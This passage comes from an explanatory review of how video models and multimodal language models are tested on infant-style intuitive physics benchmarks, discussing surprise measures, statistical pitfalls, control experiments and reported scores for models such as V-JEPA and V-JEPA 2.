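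Averaging errors over the whole picture raises a similar problem, because a vanished ball affects a small part of each frame and errors elsewhere can outweigh the error there. Xu and Cai marked where and when each violation became visible and compared the errors in that region with the errors over the whole picture. For one pair, D was 0.069 in the marked region and −0.017 overall, so the usual method counted a correct local response as a failure. Early in the training of one V-JEPA model, the two methods disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs.

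### How much the model can remember

The models in these tests process short stretches of video, often 16 frames at a time. At six frames a second, 16 frames cover 2.7 seconds. That is barely long enough to include both a ball's disappearance behind a screen and its expected return two seconds later, and it is too short if the screen hides the ball for five seconds. Researchers can cover eight seconds by lowering the rate to two frames a second, but a ball travelling at 30 centimetres a second then moves 15 centimetres between frames, which makes its motion harder to follow.

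Researchers must also divide each window between context and prediction. A long context gives the model more information, but its error isn't measured on the context frames, so an early violation can go unscored. Bordes and colleagues solve this by starting with a short context and gradually lengthening it, so that the model has to predict every frame after the first.

There is no obviously correct choice for these settings. Garrido and colleagues used the context length that gave the best result for each physical property, and they say this shows the best performance a model can reach. They note that infants don't get this help, because nobody tells them which property the experiment is about. Bordes and colleagues also report the best of several runs, and acknowledge that this inflates accuracy when results are noisy. If a model guesses on 100 pairs under ten independent settings, its best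 score will be about 58% on average. Real settings are not independent, so the inflation is smaller, but a score in the high fifties on a small set of videos means little if the researchers chose the settings after seeing the results.

### Pairs or single videos?

Outside a laboratory, an impossible video doesn't come with a matching possible one, so another version of the test checks whether impossible videos in general get higher surprise scores than possible ones. Riochet and colleagues measure how often a randomly chosen impossible video scores as less plausible than a randomly chosen possible one. This is harder because a possible video of a cluttered scene may be less predictable than an impossible video of a bare one. For one of their models, the error rate on violations in plain view rose from 7% within matched sets to 37% across all videos.

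People in these studies rate videos one at a time, so comparing their accuracy with a model's pairwise accuracy favours the model. The human raters for IntPhys 2 had some help, though, because each eventually saw all four videos of a scene, in random order.

### Models that need a different measure

Video diffusion models do not predict the future from the past, so they have no prediction error of this kind. Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *LikePhys*, use their training task instead. They add the same random noise to both videos of a pair, ask the model to identify the noise, and average the error over several noise levels:

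L(x) = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise, xₜ is the video x with noise at level t, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. A lower error suggests that the model assigns the video a higher likelihood. Yuan and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the possible video does not have the lower error, so chance is 50% and a lower score is better.

The error only gives a bound on likelihood, so one video can have a lower error than another without being more likely, although Yuan and colleagues treat ranking by error as equivalent to ranking by likelihood. The model also processes the whole clip at once, so the test measures how typical the clip is overall, not what the model expects to happen next. The videos in each pair match in lighting, camera angle and texture, but the pairs do not swap outcomes between settings as the IntPhys sets do. A model with a fixed preference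 for one kind of outcome can therefore score well above or below 50%. In the scenario where an object strikes a pyramid, several models favoured the impossible version more than 80% of the time.

Autoregressive models, which predict a video code by code, offer a more direct measure. They assign a probability to every possible next code, so the surprise at the code that actually comes next can be

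surprise = −log p(next code | earlier codes)

Riochet and colleagues allow surprise scores based on log probability, which account for uncertainty. If a child takes the ball in half of all clips, a well-calibrated model will get the same score whether or not the ball returns, whereas a distance measure penalises whichever outcome the model didn't predict. Bordes and colleagues nevertheless used a distance for NVIDIA's Cosmos model, comparing the codes it predicted with the actual ones. They also converted the predicted codes back into pixels and compared those. On the original IntPhys videos, comparing pixels gave chance performance and comparing codes gave about 85%, so a failure can come from the way researchers read a model's predictions.

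Language models that accept video are given a written question. In *GRASP*, Jassim, Holubar and colleagues (2023) show one video and ask whether something in it, such as "the trajectory of the ball", is plausible. This wording indicates what to watch. Garrido and colleagues show both videos and ask which one breaks the laws of physics. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to choose in 10–15% of cases, for instance by answering that both were plausible, and these counted as errors. A model that failed to choose this often and guessed the rest would score about 44%, slightly below the usual chance level of 50%.

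The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Bordes and colleagues found that the best prompt for one language model was not always the best for another, and that some models did better when asked for "yes" or "no" than for 1 or 0. A model may also answer wrongly because it fails to recognise the objects or to connect them with the words. GRASP therefore has a first level that asks only about things like colour, shape and direction of movement.

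### What the benchmarks contain

Much of the research uses five collections of videos. DeepMind developed Physical Concepts, and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) developed InfLevel with psychologists who study infants.

| Benchmark | Principles | Footage | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Permanence, constancy of shape, continuity | Simple rendered scenes | Public only for a small development set |
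| Physical Concepts | Permanence, continuity, solidity, constancy of properties, inertia | Rendered clips of 15 frames | Public |
| InfLevel | Continuity, solidity, gravity | Films from an infant laboratory, plus simulated versions | Public, but the rules forbid training on the videos |
| GRASP | Eight, including support, collision and inertia | Simple rendered scenes | Public |
| IntPhys 2 | Permanence, immutability, continuity, solidity | Realistic rendered scenes, often with a moving camera | Withheld for 344 of 1,416 videos |

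IntPhys is the most tightly controlled of these benchmarks. It varies the number of objects, their motion and whether the violation happens in view or behind a screen. But when an object's path became discontinuous behind a screen, human raters made errors 47% of the time, barely better than guessing. GRASP covers more principles, with 128 possible and 128 impossible videos for each of 16 tests. It was designed for judging single videos, and Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks could sometimes exploit accidental differences between the videos in a pair.

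InfLevel is the benchmark closest to a real infant experiment. Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, give the example of a person who drops a ball into a cup. The ball should fall through if the cup has no bottom and stay in the cup if it has one. In the laboratory films, the viewer has to learn from an earlier demonstration whether the cup has a bottom. Garrido and colleagues point out that the solidity and gravity tests are impossible without that demonstration and need more memory than models had at the time. A low score on these tests is therefore not good evidence that a model has no expectation about gravity. AI2's *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI* forbids training on the videos because the benchmark would then test what a model can learn from them instead of what it already expects.

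IntPhys 2 hides something in every scene, usually for longer than earlier benchmarks do. An object such as a hot-air balloon may block the view, or the camera may turn away and back. Bordes and colleagues wanted to replace the artificial rising screens of IntPhys, and people do much better on the new videos. But the longer gaps are harder for models. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 did best with windows of under three seconds, too short to solve most of the scenes. A model can fail IntPhys 2 because it didn't retain information about the ball, even if it would have predicted the ball's path correctly.

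### Where the comparison with infants is loose

Unlike an infant's looking time, a model's prediction error does not depend on interest or mood. But it rises with anything unpredictable, such as leaves moving in the wind, which an infant might ignore. The usual test for models also lacks the habituation baseline that Kunin and colleagues used to separate novelty from impossibility.

Models get no habituation. Their weights stay fixed during the test, so showing them a rotating screen ten times would change nothing unless all ten showings fitted into the context. Matched videos partly replace habituation by cancelling out what the two events have in common. IntPhys includes 21 hours of possible events in the same style as its tests. Training on these could familiarise a model with the scenes, but Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA without training it on any of them. The human raters for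 IntPhys 2 watched ten possible videos before they started, but the language models did not because they could not process ten videos at once.

Researchers also rarely give models hint trials like the one with the two tall rabbits. A version for a model would show both rabbits at the start of the video and check whether D falls to about zero. *X-VoE* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer than most, with three settings for each scenario that test whether a model can account for what happened out of sight. The sets of four videos resemble hint trials in that the same outcome follows different beginnings, but they don't show whether a model's surprise disappears once the video provides an explanation.

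Finally, psychologists and AI researchers count success differently. Psychologists accept a small but reliable difference in average looking time as evidence of an expectation, even if many of the infants don't show it, because much of the variation between infants comes from tiredness, distraction and other noise. AI researchers measure V-JEPA by its pairwise accuracy. The model gives the same score every time it processes the same video, so if its accuracy is 60%, it gets the same four pairs in ten wrong on every run.

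## Which video models pass the infant-style tests?

The designers of the first systems to do well on tests of this kind built in the idea that scenes consist of objects, so the systems didn't have to learn it. In ADEPT, which Smith, Mei and colleagues presented in 2019, a neural network converts each frame into a rough description of the objects in it. A physics simulator then generates many slightly different ways the scene could continue, including what could happen behind a screen. ADEPT's surprise score is high if few of these match the frames that follow. ADEPT distinguished impossible scenes from possible ones better than standard networks did, and often as well as people.

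PLATO, which Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2022, had no simulator, so it had to learn from video how objects move. The researchers did mark which pixels belonged to which object, and PLATO kept a separate representation of each object. It showed the expected difference in surprise for all five principles in the Physical Concepts benchmark after training on as little as 28 hours of video. Similar networks without separate object representations did much worse.

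Garrido and colleagues regard systems with hand-coded objects as a possible computational version of the core-knowledge hypothesis. They tested V-JEPA to find out whether a general-purpose video model could succeed without any built-in representation of objects.

### V-JEPA against an untrained network

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on the laboratory films of InfLevel. The pixel predictor VideoMAEv2 and the language models Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did only slightly better than networks with random weights.

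To compare principles, Garrido and colleagues trained five V-JEPA models somewhat smaller than the one that scored 98%. They tested these against 20 untrained networks, which can score above 50%. The table gives average pairwise accuracy for the principles on which training reliably helped.

| Benchmark | Principle | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
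| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Constancy of shape | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

Training did not reliably change V-JEPA's performance on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity and solidity in InfLevel. The GRASP failures are more informative, because on InfLevel the model could not retain the demonstration it needed. V-JEPA gave no clear sign of expecting objects to be solid, which is the principle behind the rotating screen and the ball that seems to go through a wall. Garrido and colleagues suggest that the frame rate may be too low to capture interactions between objects, or that such interactions are too rare in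 the training footage.

The headline figure of 98% has a 95% confidence interval of 95% to 99%, but this interval describes a single trained model and doesn't include variation between training runs. Among the five smaller models, object permanence scores on IntPhys had a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

V-JEPA matched or beat human raters on every principle in IntPhys's private test set. Both did worse when the violation happened behind a screen. People sometimes scored close to chance on those tests, so matching them is a modest achievement.

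### Masking, data and size

V-JEPA normally learns by filling in a large block that the trainers have removed from every frame of a clip. When Garrido and colleagues removed small pieces at random instead, accuracy fell by only about 5 points on IntPhys, compared with about 20 points on ordinary video classification. They also tried removing the last quarter of each clip in addition to the block, so that the model had to predict the future. Accuracy on IntPhys did not improve and seemed to fall slightly, which is odd because the test requires predicting the future.

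The choice of footage mattered much more. Models trained on instructional videos, such as cooking tutorials, did best. Models trained on clips of activities such as basketball also beat chance, but those trained only on Something-Something, which has short clips of simple actions like throwing or uncovering something, barely did. The amount of footage doesn't explain the difference, because Something-Something has around 200,000 clips of a few seconds each, or very roughly 200 hours, while a model trained on just 128 hours of instructional video scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys. Model size mattered less, and a model with 115 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) still scored over 85%.

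The 128-hour result is less comparable to a young infant's experience than it sounds, because the model went through its clips about 2,000 times. Garrido and colleagues kept the amount of computation fixed, so every model processed the equivalent of 30 years of video.

Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics through the general principle of predicting in a learned representation space, and "does not require hardwired core knowledge". Their evidence is good for object permanence, continuity and shape in simple scenes. Four months later, some of the same researchers published a harder test.

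### IntPhys 2

The table shows the share of correct answers that Bordes and colleagues reported in 2025 for IntPhys 2, along with scores on the original IntPhys.

| Model | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set | IntPhys |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 57.5% | 56.4% | 87.2% |
| V-JEPA | 53.8% | 54.7% | 98.3% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.8% | 53.5% | 59.4% |
| Cosmos | 49.4% | 48.8% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.6% | 56.1% | 56.4% |
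| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 53.2% | – |
| People | 96.4% | 92.4% | – |

Differences of a few points mean little here. If a model guesses on n pairs, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The standard error for a model that guesses is 2.2 percentage points on the 506 pairs in the main set and 3.8 points on the 172 held-out pairs. For most models, the main-set score is the best of about a dozen runs. If a model guessed on all 506 pairs in 12 independent runs, its best score would average about 53.6%. V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 scored no higher than that.

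V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is harder to attribute to luck, since a guessing model would do that well in fewer than one in 200 sets of 12 runs. On the held-out set, each model ran once with its best settings from the main set. V-JEPA 2 got 97 of the 172 pairs right, and a guessing model would do at least as well about one time in 18. V-JEPA 2 probably picks up a little about the physics, or about something correlated with it.

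The language models and people judged one video at a time, which gives more answers to count. There are 1,012 in the main set and 344 in the held-out set, with standard errors of about 1.6 and 2.7 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore a little over two standard errors above chance on the held-out videos. Because the tasks differ, the table doesn't show whether Gemini or V-JEPA 2 judges physics better, but people are far ahead of both.

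Bordes and colleagues found that the predictive models were also close to chance when the camera stayed still, so camera movement alone is unlikely to explain the low scores. Complicated scenery doesn't seem to explain them either, since V-JEPA 2 scored 54% on the scenes with simple shapes and bright colours and 59% on the most realistic ones. (The simple group is small, so the difference may be noise.) Memory is a more likely cause, because the new videos hide objects for longer. The language models' answers could also change between renderings of a scene that looked identical to a person, and most of the models got worse when given more frames.

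More training video has not steadily improved scores on these tests. V-JEPA 2 learned from far more video than V-JEPA but scored 11 points lower on the original IntPhys.

### Scores from 2026

Newer results for video models are in much the same range. In *PhiZero*, Shang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a model that describes the changes in a clip with a sequence of learned codes and predicts the codes before turning them into video. They chose between matched videos by picking the one whose code sequence the model assigned a higher probability. PhiZero scored 56.3% on IntPhys 2. Their comparison table presents this as the best result but leaves out V-JEPA 2, which scored higher.

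*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World* (2026) reports that probes trained on the internal states of a larger version of V-JEPA 2 could tell possible events from impossible ones about 58% of the time. On GRASP, *Time-JEPA* (2026), a model trained on physical time series as well as video, scored 57.8%, 2.2 points above a matched model trained without the time series. V-JEPA had scored 66% on GRASP in 2025, but Garrido and colleagues chose the best context length for each principle.

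The highest published score on IntPhys 2, 93.3%, comes from a combination of image encoders rather than a video model. In *GEOPHYS*, Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) measured how smoothly the encoders' output changes from frame to frame. Individual encoders scored 59–62%. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the encoders represent physics.

Two open language models from the previous generation did no better than chance. *From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that InternVL2.5 correctly judged 93% of the possible videos in IntPhys 2 and 7% of the impossible ones. It judged nearly every video to be possible, so it scored 50% overall. VideoLLaMA3 showed the same tendency and scored 49%.

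Zhao and colleagues then trained both models on 660 pairs of videos with written explanations. On the researchers' own test, the share of pairs for which InternVL2.5 judged both videos correctly rose from 13% to 46%, compared with 25% for random answers. On IntPhys 2, the two models called videos impossible much more often, but their overall scores rose only to 51% and 52%, so the training had mostly corrected a bias toward answering "possible".

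These results don't show how well the leading language models of late 2026 would do, because the studies mostly used newer models as tools rather than testing them. For example, Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade written explanations, and *PhysMRV* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label physical rules but ran its tests on smaller open models such as Qwen3-VL. The GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores show what models could do in 2025, so they don't set a limit on what current models can do.

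Meta's *Leaderboard* is the best place for an up-to-date comparison, because it scores submissions on the held-out videos, whose answers are private. Anyone can download the answers to the main set, so a model released since June 2025 might have been trained on them.

### Twelve video generators on LikePhys

LikePhys tests video diffusion models, which the other tests mostly leave out. It has 650 matched pairs of possible and impossible videos in 12 scenarios, including colliding balls, draped cloth, flowing water and moving shadows. Internò and colleagues report pairwise accuracy for all 12 generators in the benchmark, with averages over scenarios ranging from 39% for AnimateDiff to 56% for Hunyuan Video. Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX 1.5 were close behind Hunyuan. PhiZero, a later model, picked the possible video 58% of the time, based on the error rate Shang and colleagues report.

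The scores behind these averages vary widely by scenario. One version of CogVideoX got 77% of the pairs with shadows right, but only 19% of those with a flag in the wind. Hunyuan scored 78% on pendulums and 23% on the flag. Scores this far below 50% suggest a fixed preference for one kind of outcome, and the pairs in LikePhys do not cancel out such a preference.

The swings also make the averages less certain than you would expect from 650 pairs. If we treat the 12 scenarios as a sample of those the researchers could have chosen, the standard error of Hunyuan's average is nearly 5 points, so its score of 56% is not clearly different from chance. The newer generators do tend to score higher than the older ones. Larger models don't always score higher, though, since the smaller of two CogVideoX versions scored slightly above the larger one.

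### Would children's own view of the world help?

Internet video may be the wrong training data. Tutorials have cuts, captions and camera angles chosen by adults, whereas infants watch the same few rooms for months and see what happens when they drop things. Two groups have trained models on video from head-mounted cameras worn by children.

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* reports that a V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from three children aged 6 to 32 months, scored 50% on IntPhys 2. In the same study, the model that Garrido and colleagues had trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, and V-JEPA 2 scored 52%. The paper concludes that changing the amount and kind of video may not be enough, and it suggests adding information about the child's own movements.

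The experiment provides little evidence for or against that suggestion, because all the models scored so close to chance that the test could not have shown one kind of footage to be better than another. The original IntPhys would have been more informative, because the tutorial model had already done well on it. The study also shows how much the settings matter, since Bordes and colleagues had reported 57.5% for V-JEPA 2.

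In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different model and an easier test. They used 868 hours of BabyView, a collection of head-camera video from 34 children. Their model sees one frame and a tenth of another, taken a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the few visible pieces of the second to work out what moved.

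In the physics test, a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. The model receives the first frame and the hand's new position, and must predict where the objects go. The model was right nearly every time in most categories, and did about as well after training on 132 hours of video from one child. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% with its usual training, but not when trained on BabyView.

Footage from a child's point of view can contain enough information to learn how objects respond to a hand, at least over half a second. Whether a model learns this depends heavily on the training task. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, performance on their other visual tasks fell substantially, whereas Garrido and colleagues found that the choice of masking made little difference to V-JEPA. One reason for the difference may be that Aw and colleagues test their model by altering a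 few visible pieces and seeing how its prediction changes, which only works if those pieces carry the information about movement. V-JEPA 2 wasn't designed for this kind of test, and Aw and colleagues caution that its low scores do not prove that it failed to learn.

Their physics test is also lenient. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than the first frame is, so the model only has to do better than predicting that nothing moves. The test uses only two frames, so it cannot cover object permanence.

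### Does object knowledge have to be built in?

In 2022 the evidence favoured building object representations into video models, because PLATO, which had them, passed tests that similar networks without them failed. V-JEPA has since shown that they aren't necessary for every test, because it does very well without them at detecting when something vanishes or changes shape in a simple scene. It also has no simulator, and its training videos had no object labels.

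Such expectations can therefore come from general-purpose learning, whether or not infants acquire them that way. But V-JEPA did best on tests of how a single object behaves by itself. It has not yet shown a reliable expectation of solidity, which is as central to core knowledge as object permanence.

"Built in" can also refer to how a system learns rather than what it knows. V-JEPA's designers chose its architecture and trained it to predict hidden parts of a scene. Aw and colleagues describe their own model as a form of "architectural nativism", in which the network's design, its learning method and the procedures for getting answers out of it are innate, while knowledge of the world comes from experience. They think evolution could have supplied these innate parts because they are compact enough for genes to encode. On this view, infants don't need an innate belief that objects persist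 if their brains can readily learn it from what they see.

Results on IntPhys 2 are the main reason to doubt that current models have learned that objects persist. An infant who expects a hidden toy to persist should expect the same of a ball behind a screen and a cup behind a hot-air balloon. The model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored above 70% on every principle in IntPhys but 54% on IntPhys 2. If it did learn that objects persist, what it learned did not generalize to the longer and more realistic scenes in IntPhys 2.

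## Is the model surprised by the physics or by something else?

When a red ball vanishes from the middle of a brown table, the event is physically impossible because objects persist, but it is also visually unusual. The patch where the ball was turns brown from one frame to the next, while everything around it stays the same. That almost never happens in real footage, where things slide out of view gradually. A network could learn that such sudden, isolated changes are rare without any notion of a ball, and its prediction error would still jump when the ball vanished.

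Hu and colleagues raise this objection to the claims made for V-JEPA. The second regularity belongs to what they call low-level motion statistics, the way small parts of a picture usually change from frame to frame. Psychologists have similarly debated whether infants respond to impossibility or to perceptual novelty. Researchers can test the two explanations more directly with models, because they can render any event and show it to a model thousands of times, whereas infants would lose interest.

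### Upside down and backwards

Hu and her co-authors at MIT transformed whole clips from GRASP and IntPhys in three ways. Mirroring a clip from left to right doesn't change its physics, since a ball can roll either way. Turning it upside down makes things fall upwards. Running it backwards makes a ball that had rolled to a stop start moving by itself and speed up. All three preserve the motion statistics, so a model that responds only to unusual motion should treat them alike. A model that has learned about gravity and inertia should have higher errors for the upside-down and backward clips, but not for the mirrored ones.

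On GRASP, V-JEPA behaved as we would expect from a model that understands gravity and inertia. But on IntPhys, its error rose for mirrored clips and not for upside-down or backward ones.

No physical principle explains a higher error for a mirror image, and training doesn't easily explain it either. Xu and Cai trained a V-JEPA model with a procedure close to the original one and flipped clips horizontally during training, which leaves the network no obvious reason to prefer one direction. The missing response to backward clips is easier to reconcile with a model that has learned physics, because a ball crossing the scene at a steady speed is physically plausible in both directions. The missing response to upside-down clips is harder to reconcile with such a model when the clips show objects resting on the ground.

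The good result on GRASP has a second explanation. An upside-down clip has its floor at the top and its light coming from below, and a network could learn from still pictures that this is unusual. Its error might then rise even if nothing in the clip moved. The backward clips are better evidence for V-JEPA, because every frame is ordinary and only the order is wrong. The model may still have learned only a statistical rule about which way things speed up. If that rule held across many kinds of scene, it would be hard to distinguish from an expectation about gravity, but V-JEPA's response did not carry over from one set of simple rendered scenes to another.

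Hu and colleagues presented this work as a conference poster in May 2026. Their abstract gives the direction of each result but no effect sizes, and they are still extending the comparison to people and to other models.

### Errors in the right place

If a model is responding to a ball's disappearance, its error should rise where the ball ought to be. An average over the whole picture can give the right result because of something unrelated elsewhere in the picture. To guard against this, Xu and Cai used a local measure that compares errors only where the object's outline differs between the two videos of a pair.

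The local and whole-picture verdicts disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%) for a model early in its training on head-camera video from children. The disagreements went both ways.

| | Whole picture right | Whole picture wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local measure right | 47 | 24 |
| Local measure wrong | 19 | 60 |

The model got 19 pairs right only when error was measured over the whole picture. In one of them, the overall difference in error was 0.0007 in the correct direction, but the difference at the marked spot was 0.032 in the wrong direction, so the model got credit for errors in the background.

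The 28.7% figure shows that the choice of measure can change a verdict, but not how often whole-picture scores mislead researchers about a model that has learned something. The row and column totals show that this model was right on 71 pairs (47%) by the local measure and 66 (44%) by the other. Neither result is better than guessing, and two measures of a model that is guessing can disagree for no interesting reason. The two measures agreed on about 89% of pairs before training, about 59% after 12,000 steps and about 89% again at the end, when accuracy on Physical Concepts was still near 50%.

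Some of the comparisons between fully trained models are more informative. A V-JEPA model trained on SAYCam was right on about 80% of the continuity pairs when Xu and Cai scored the whole picture, but on only 54% when they scored just the place where the violation was visible. Most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the scene. The original large V-JEPA rose from about 68% to 73%, and it and V-JEPA 2 both kept relatively high scores on whether objects stay the same. None of the four models reached 50% on inertia by either measure. If the 150 pairs are spread evenly over five principles, each percentage is based on 30 pairs, so the rise from 68% to 73% amounts to one or two pairs. The fall from 80% to 54% is harder to attribute to chance.

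Movement may bias the comparison even when errors are measured only at the marked spot. In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models had larger errors there for the possible video than for the impossible one. Xu and Cai suspect this is because the possible video still has a moving object in that spot, while the impossible one has only bare background, which is easier to predict. If they are right, the effect makes a model look worse when an object vanishes and better when one appears from nowhere.

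Local scoring also does not answer the objection about low-level statistics. When a ball disappears in plain view, the picture changes abruptly at the same place and time as the physical violation.

### A platform and a gap

A better way to separate the two explanations is to keep the motion the same and change whether it is lawful. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, rendered a ball falling towards a small platform. The platform was solid in half of the clips and had a gap in the middle in the other half. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform, which is lawful only if the platform is solid, or kept falling to a lower height, which is lawful only if there is a gap.

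They rendered 256 versions with different ball sizes, starting positions, cameras and colours. A large version of V-JEPA 2 received the first second of each clip and predicted representations of the remaining three seconds. The ball reached the platform about a fifth of a second after the model's input ended. Within each setting, the stopping and falling clips differed only after that input, so the model made the same prediction for both. The last column shows the average D, impossible minus possible.

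| Below the ball | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | −0.0067 |
| Gap | Impossible | Possible | +0.0069 |

A model that took account of the platform would have a positive D in both rows. V-JEPA 2 had a higher error for stopping whether or not stopping was lawful, by 0.0067 over the platform and 0.0069 over the gap. Replacing the platform with a gap therefore changed this difference by 0.0002, less than the margin of error of about 0.0007 on each figure. The reversal was just as clear when the whole clip had a different tint.

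V-JEPA 2 favors the video in which the ball falls, whether there is a gap or a platform beneath it. Testing only the gap would have suggested that the model expects unsupported objects to fall, while testing only the platform would have suggested that it expects them to fall through solid matter. IntPhys uses sets of four videos to cancel out this kind of fixed preference. Hristov and colleagues do not establish where the preference comes from. One simple possibility is that the model extends the motion it has just seen, so a ball that is already falling keeps falling.

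The experiment covers one kind of scene, with a small range of cameras, colours and lighting. It also requires the model to predict three seconds at once, which is difficult. Garrido and colleagues used a sliding window, which gives a model new frames at every step, and V-JEPA 2's predictions might depend more on the platform under that procedure. The experiment also measures only the error score, so it can't rule out that the network holds information about the platform that its predictor doesn't use.

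Even so, the test casts doubt on scores from pairs that don't cross outcomes with settings. V-JEPA's best result on GRASP was 98%, for support, but untrained networks averaged 58% on the same pairs, which suggests that something other than physics distinguishes some of the videos. V-JEPA should be tested on a crossed version of those pairs.

### Does a high score mean the same thing everywhere?

An alarm, for example, would have to judge a single video without a matched one for comparison. This requires a score threshold, which is useful only if a given score means about the same thing in different scenes. This consistency is a form of calibration.

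Hristov and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated possible from impossible clips in 24 scenes, then applied it unchanged to the other 256.

| Below the ball | False alarms on possible clips | Missed impossible clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Solid platform | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Both together | 69% | 23.2% | 53.9% |

Every clip in which the ball landed on the platform and stayed there was flagged. The overall accuracy of 53.9% is reliably better than chance, but it is the average of a fairly good detector and one that is wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. On its own, the average would misleadingly look like a weak but real signal.

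Moving the threshold would not fix this. Over the platform, a random impossible clip scored higher than a random possible one only about 8% of the time, so any threshold there sorts the clips the wrong way round. Reversing the rule would work for the platform clips but fail for the gap clips. Someone who knew which setting each clip came from could use a different rule for each, but then that person would be supplying the knowledge of physics instead of the model.

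The difference in surprise between possible and impossible videos can also be small. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, the study of SAYCam-trained models, plotted the surprise of three V-JEPA models frame by frame for two pairs of videos from IntPhys 2. All three models had classified the same pair correctly and the other incorrectly. For both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same, and the paper concludes that accuracy based on average surprise is highly sensitive to noise.

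### Still frames, new colours and wrong actions

A test of physical surprise should also measure the score when nothing impossible happens. Hristov and colleagues took 192 videos of collisions, falling dominoes and objects pushed by water, cut them into 16-frame windows, and replaced each window with copies of a single frame. A person would find these frozen clips very easy to predict, but a smaller version of V-JEPA 2 had higher errors on them, on average, than on the originals. In a typical video, about 84% of the original windows had errors no higher than those of their frozen versions.

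Freezing a clip when a domino is halfway through its fall can create an impossible event, so some of this extra error might be physical surprise. But in a smaller pilot study of ten other videos, six contained a stretch with high error and almost no movement, and in all six, repeating the first frame gave an error at least as high as the original. A peak in the error therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an event occurred.

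The average error also fell slightly when the researchers shifted the hue of a whole window or darkened it, although neither change affects how dominoes topple. In both tests, the encoder processed the whole window before the researchers removed the part to predict, so information about the "future" could have leaked into the prediction. A stricter procedure might give different numbers.

With action-conditioned models, researchers can also keep the outcome fixed and change the action given to the model. Hristov and colleagues did this with LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM on a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. Error rose in all three models when they were given the reverse of the true action, so the models do use the action. The researchers then left the simulated positions alone and changed the colours, choosing changes that altered the picture about as much as the actions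 did. DINO-WM's error rose about 16 times as much for the new colours as for the reversed action, and JEPA-WM's about six times as much.

It would be unfair to count all of that against the models. Objects don't usually change colour from one moment to the next, and a sudden change violates immutability. The authors of *LeWorldModel* (2026) had used abrupt colour changes as a contrast to teleporting objects, and found consistently higher surprise for frames with a teleport than for undisturbed ones. A fairer control gives the object its new colour from the start. When Hristov and colleagues painted the block in the last of four frames only, LeWorldModel's error was 0.49 higher for a blue block than for an orange one. When they painted it in all four frames, the gap shrank to 0.11. Most of the gap therefore depended on the suddenness of the change, but the colour itself still mattered. (The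 agent in this task is blue, so a blue block may have suggested a second agent.)

### Image encoders without any video training

Internò and colleagues took the opposite approach in GEOPHYS and tested how well a method with no physics in it could do. They used four image encoders not trained on video. An encoder turns each frame into a point, so a video becomes a path. The researchers measure how irregular the path is, for example by how much its step lengths vary. They then label the video with the more irregular path in each pair as impossible, without predicting what will happen next in either video.

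Single encoders were right on 78–81% of LikePhys pairs, far above the best video generator's 56%. They scored 59–62% on IntPhys 2, slightly above V-JEPA 2.

One of the encoders, VOneNet, gets its LikePhys score of 78% from its first stage, a fixed set of filters that respond to edges at different angles, as cells early in the visual cortex do. These filters have learned nothing, so edge detectors must be able to pick up many of the impossible events in LikePhys without any knowledge of physics. A good score on such pairs is therefore weak evidence of physical knowledge, although this doesn't prove that V-JEPA relies on the same cues.

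The IntPhys 2 scores are less reliable. Each encoder's score uses the layer and measure that worked best on IntPhys 2 itself. Random guessing on 506 pairs under 50 independent settings would give a best score of about 55%, so selection alone probably doesn't explain scores of around 60%. But the same paper reports VOneNet scores between 50% and 53% at every difficulty level, which cannot average to its overall score of 61.7%.

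The encoders' responses can also have little to do with impossibility. Internò and colleagues tested one encoder, CORnet-S, on videos in which one object goes behind a screen and two come out, or two go in and one comes out. Its representation changed faster than in the matched possible video when an extra object came out and more slowly when one was missing, so its rate of change tracked the number of objects in view. While the objects were behind the screen, people's brain recordings still showed a response, but the encoder's signal fell to about zero.

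Playing a video backwards also leaves the measures unchanged, since reversing a path changes neither the lengths of its steps nor the sharpness of its turns. A video of a glass shattering gets the same scores as one of splinters jumping together into a glass. The method therefore cannot pass the reversal test that Hu and colleagues gave V-JEPA. Internò and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

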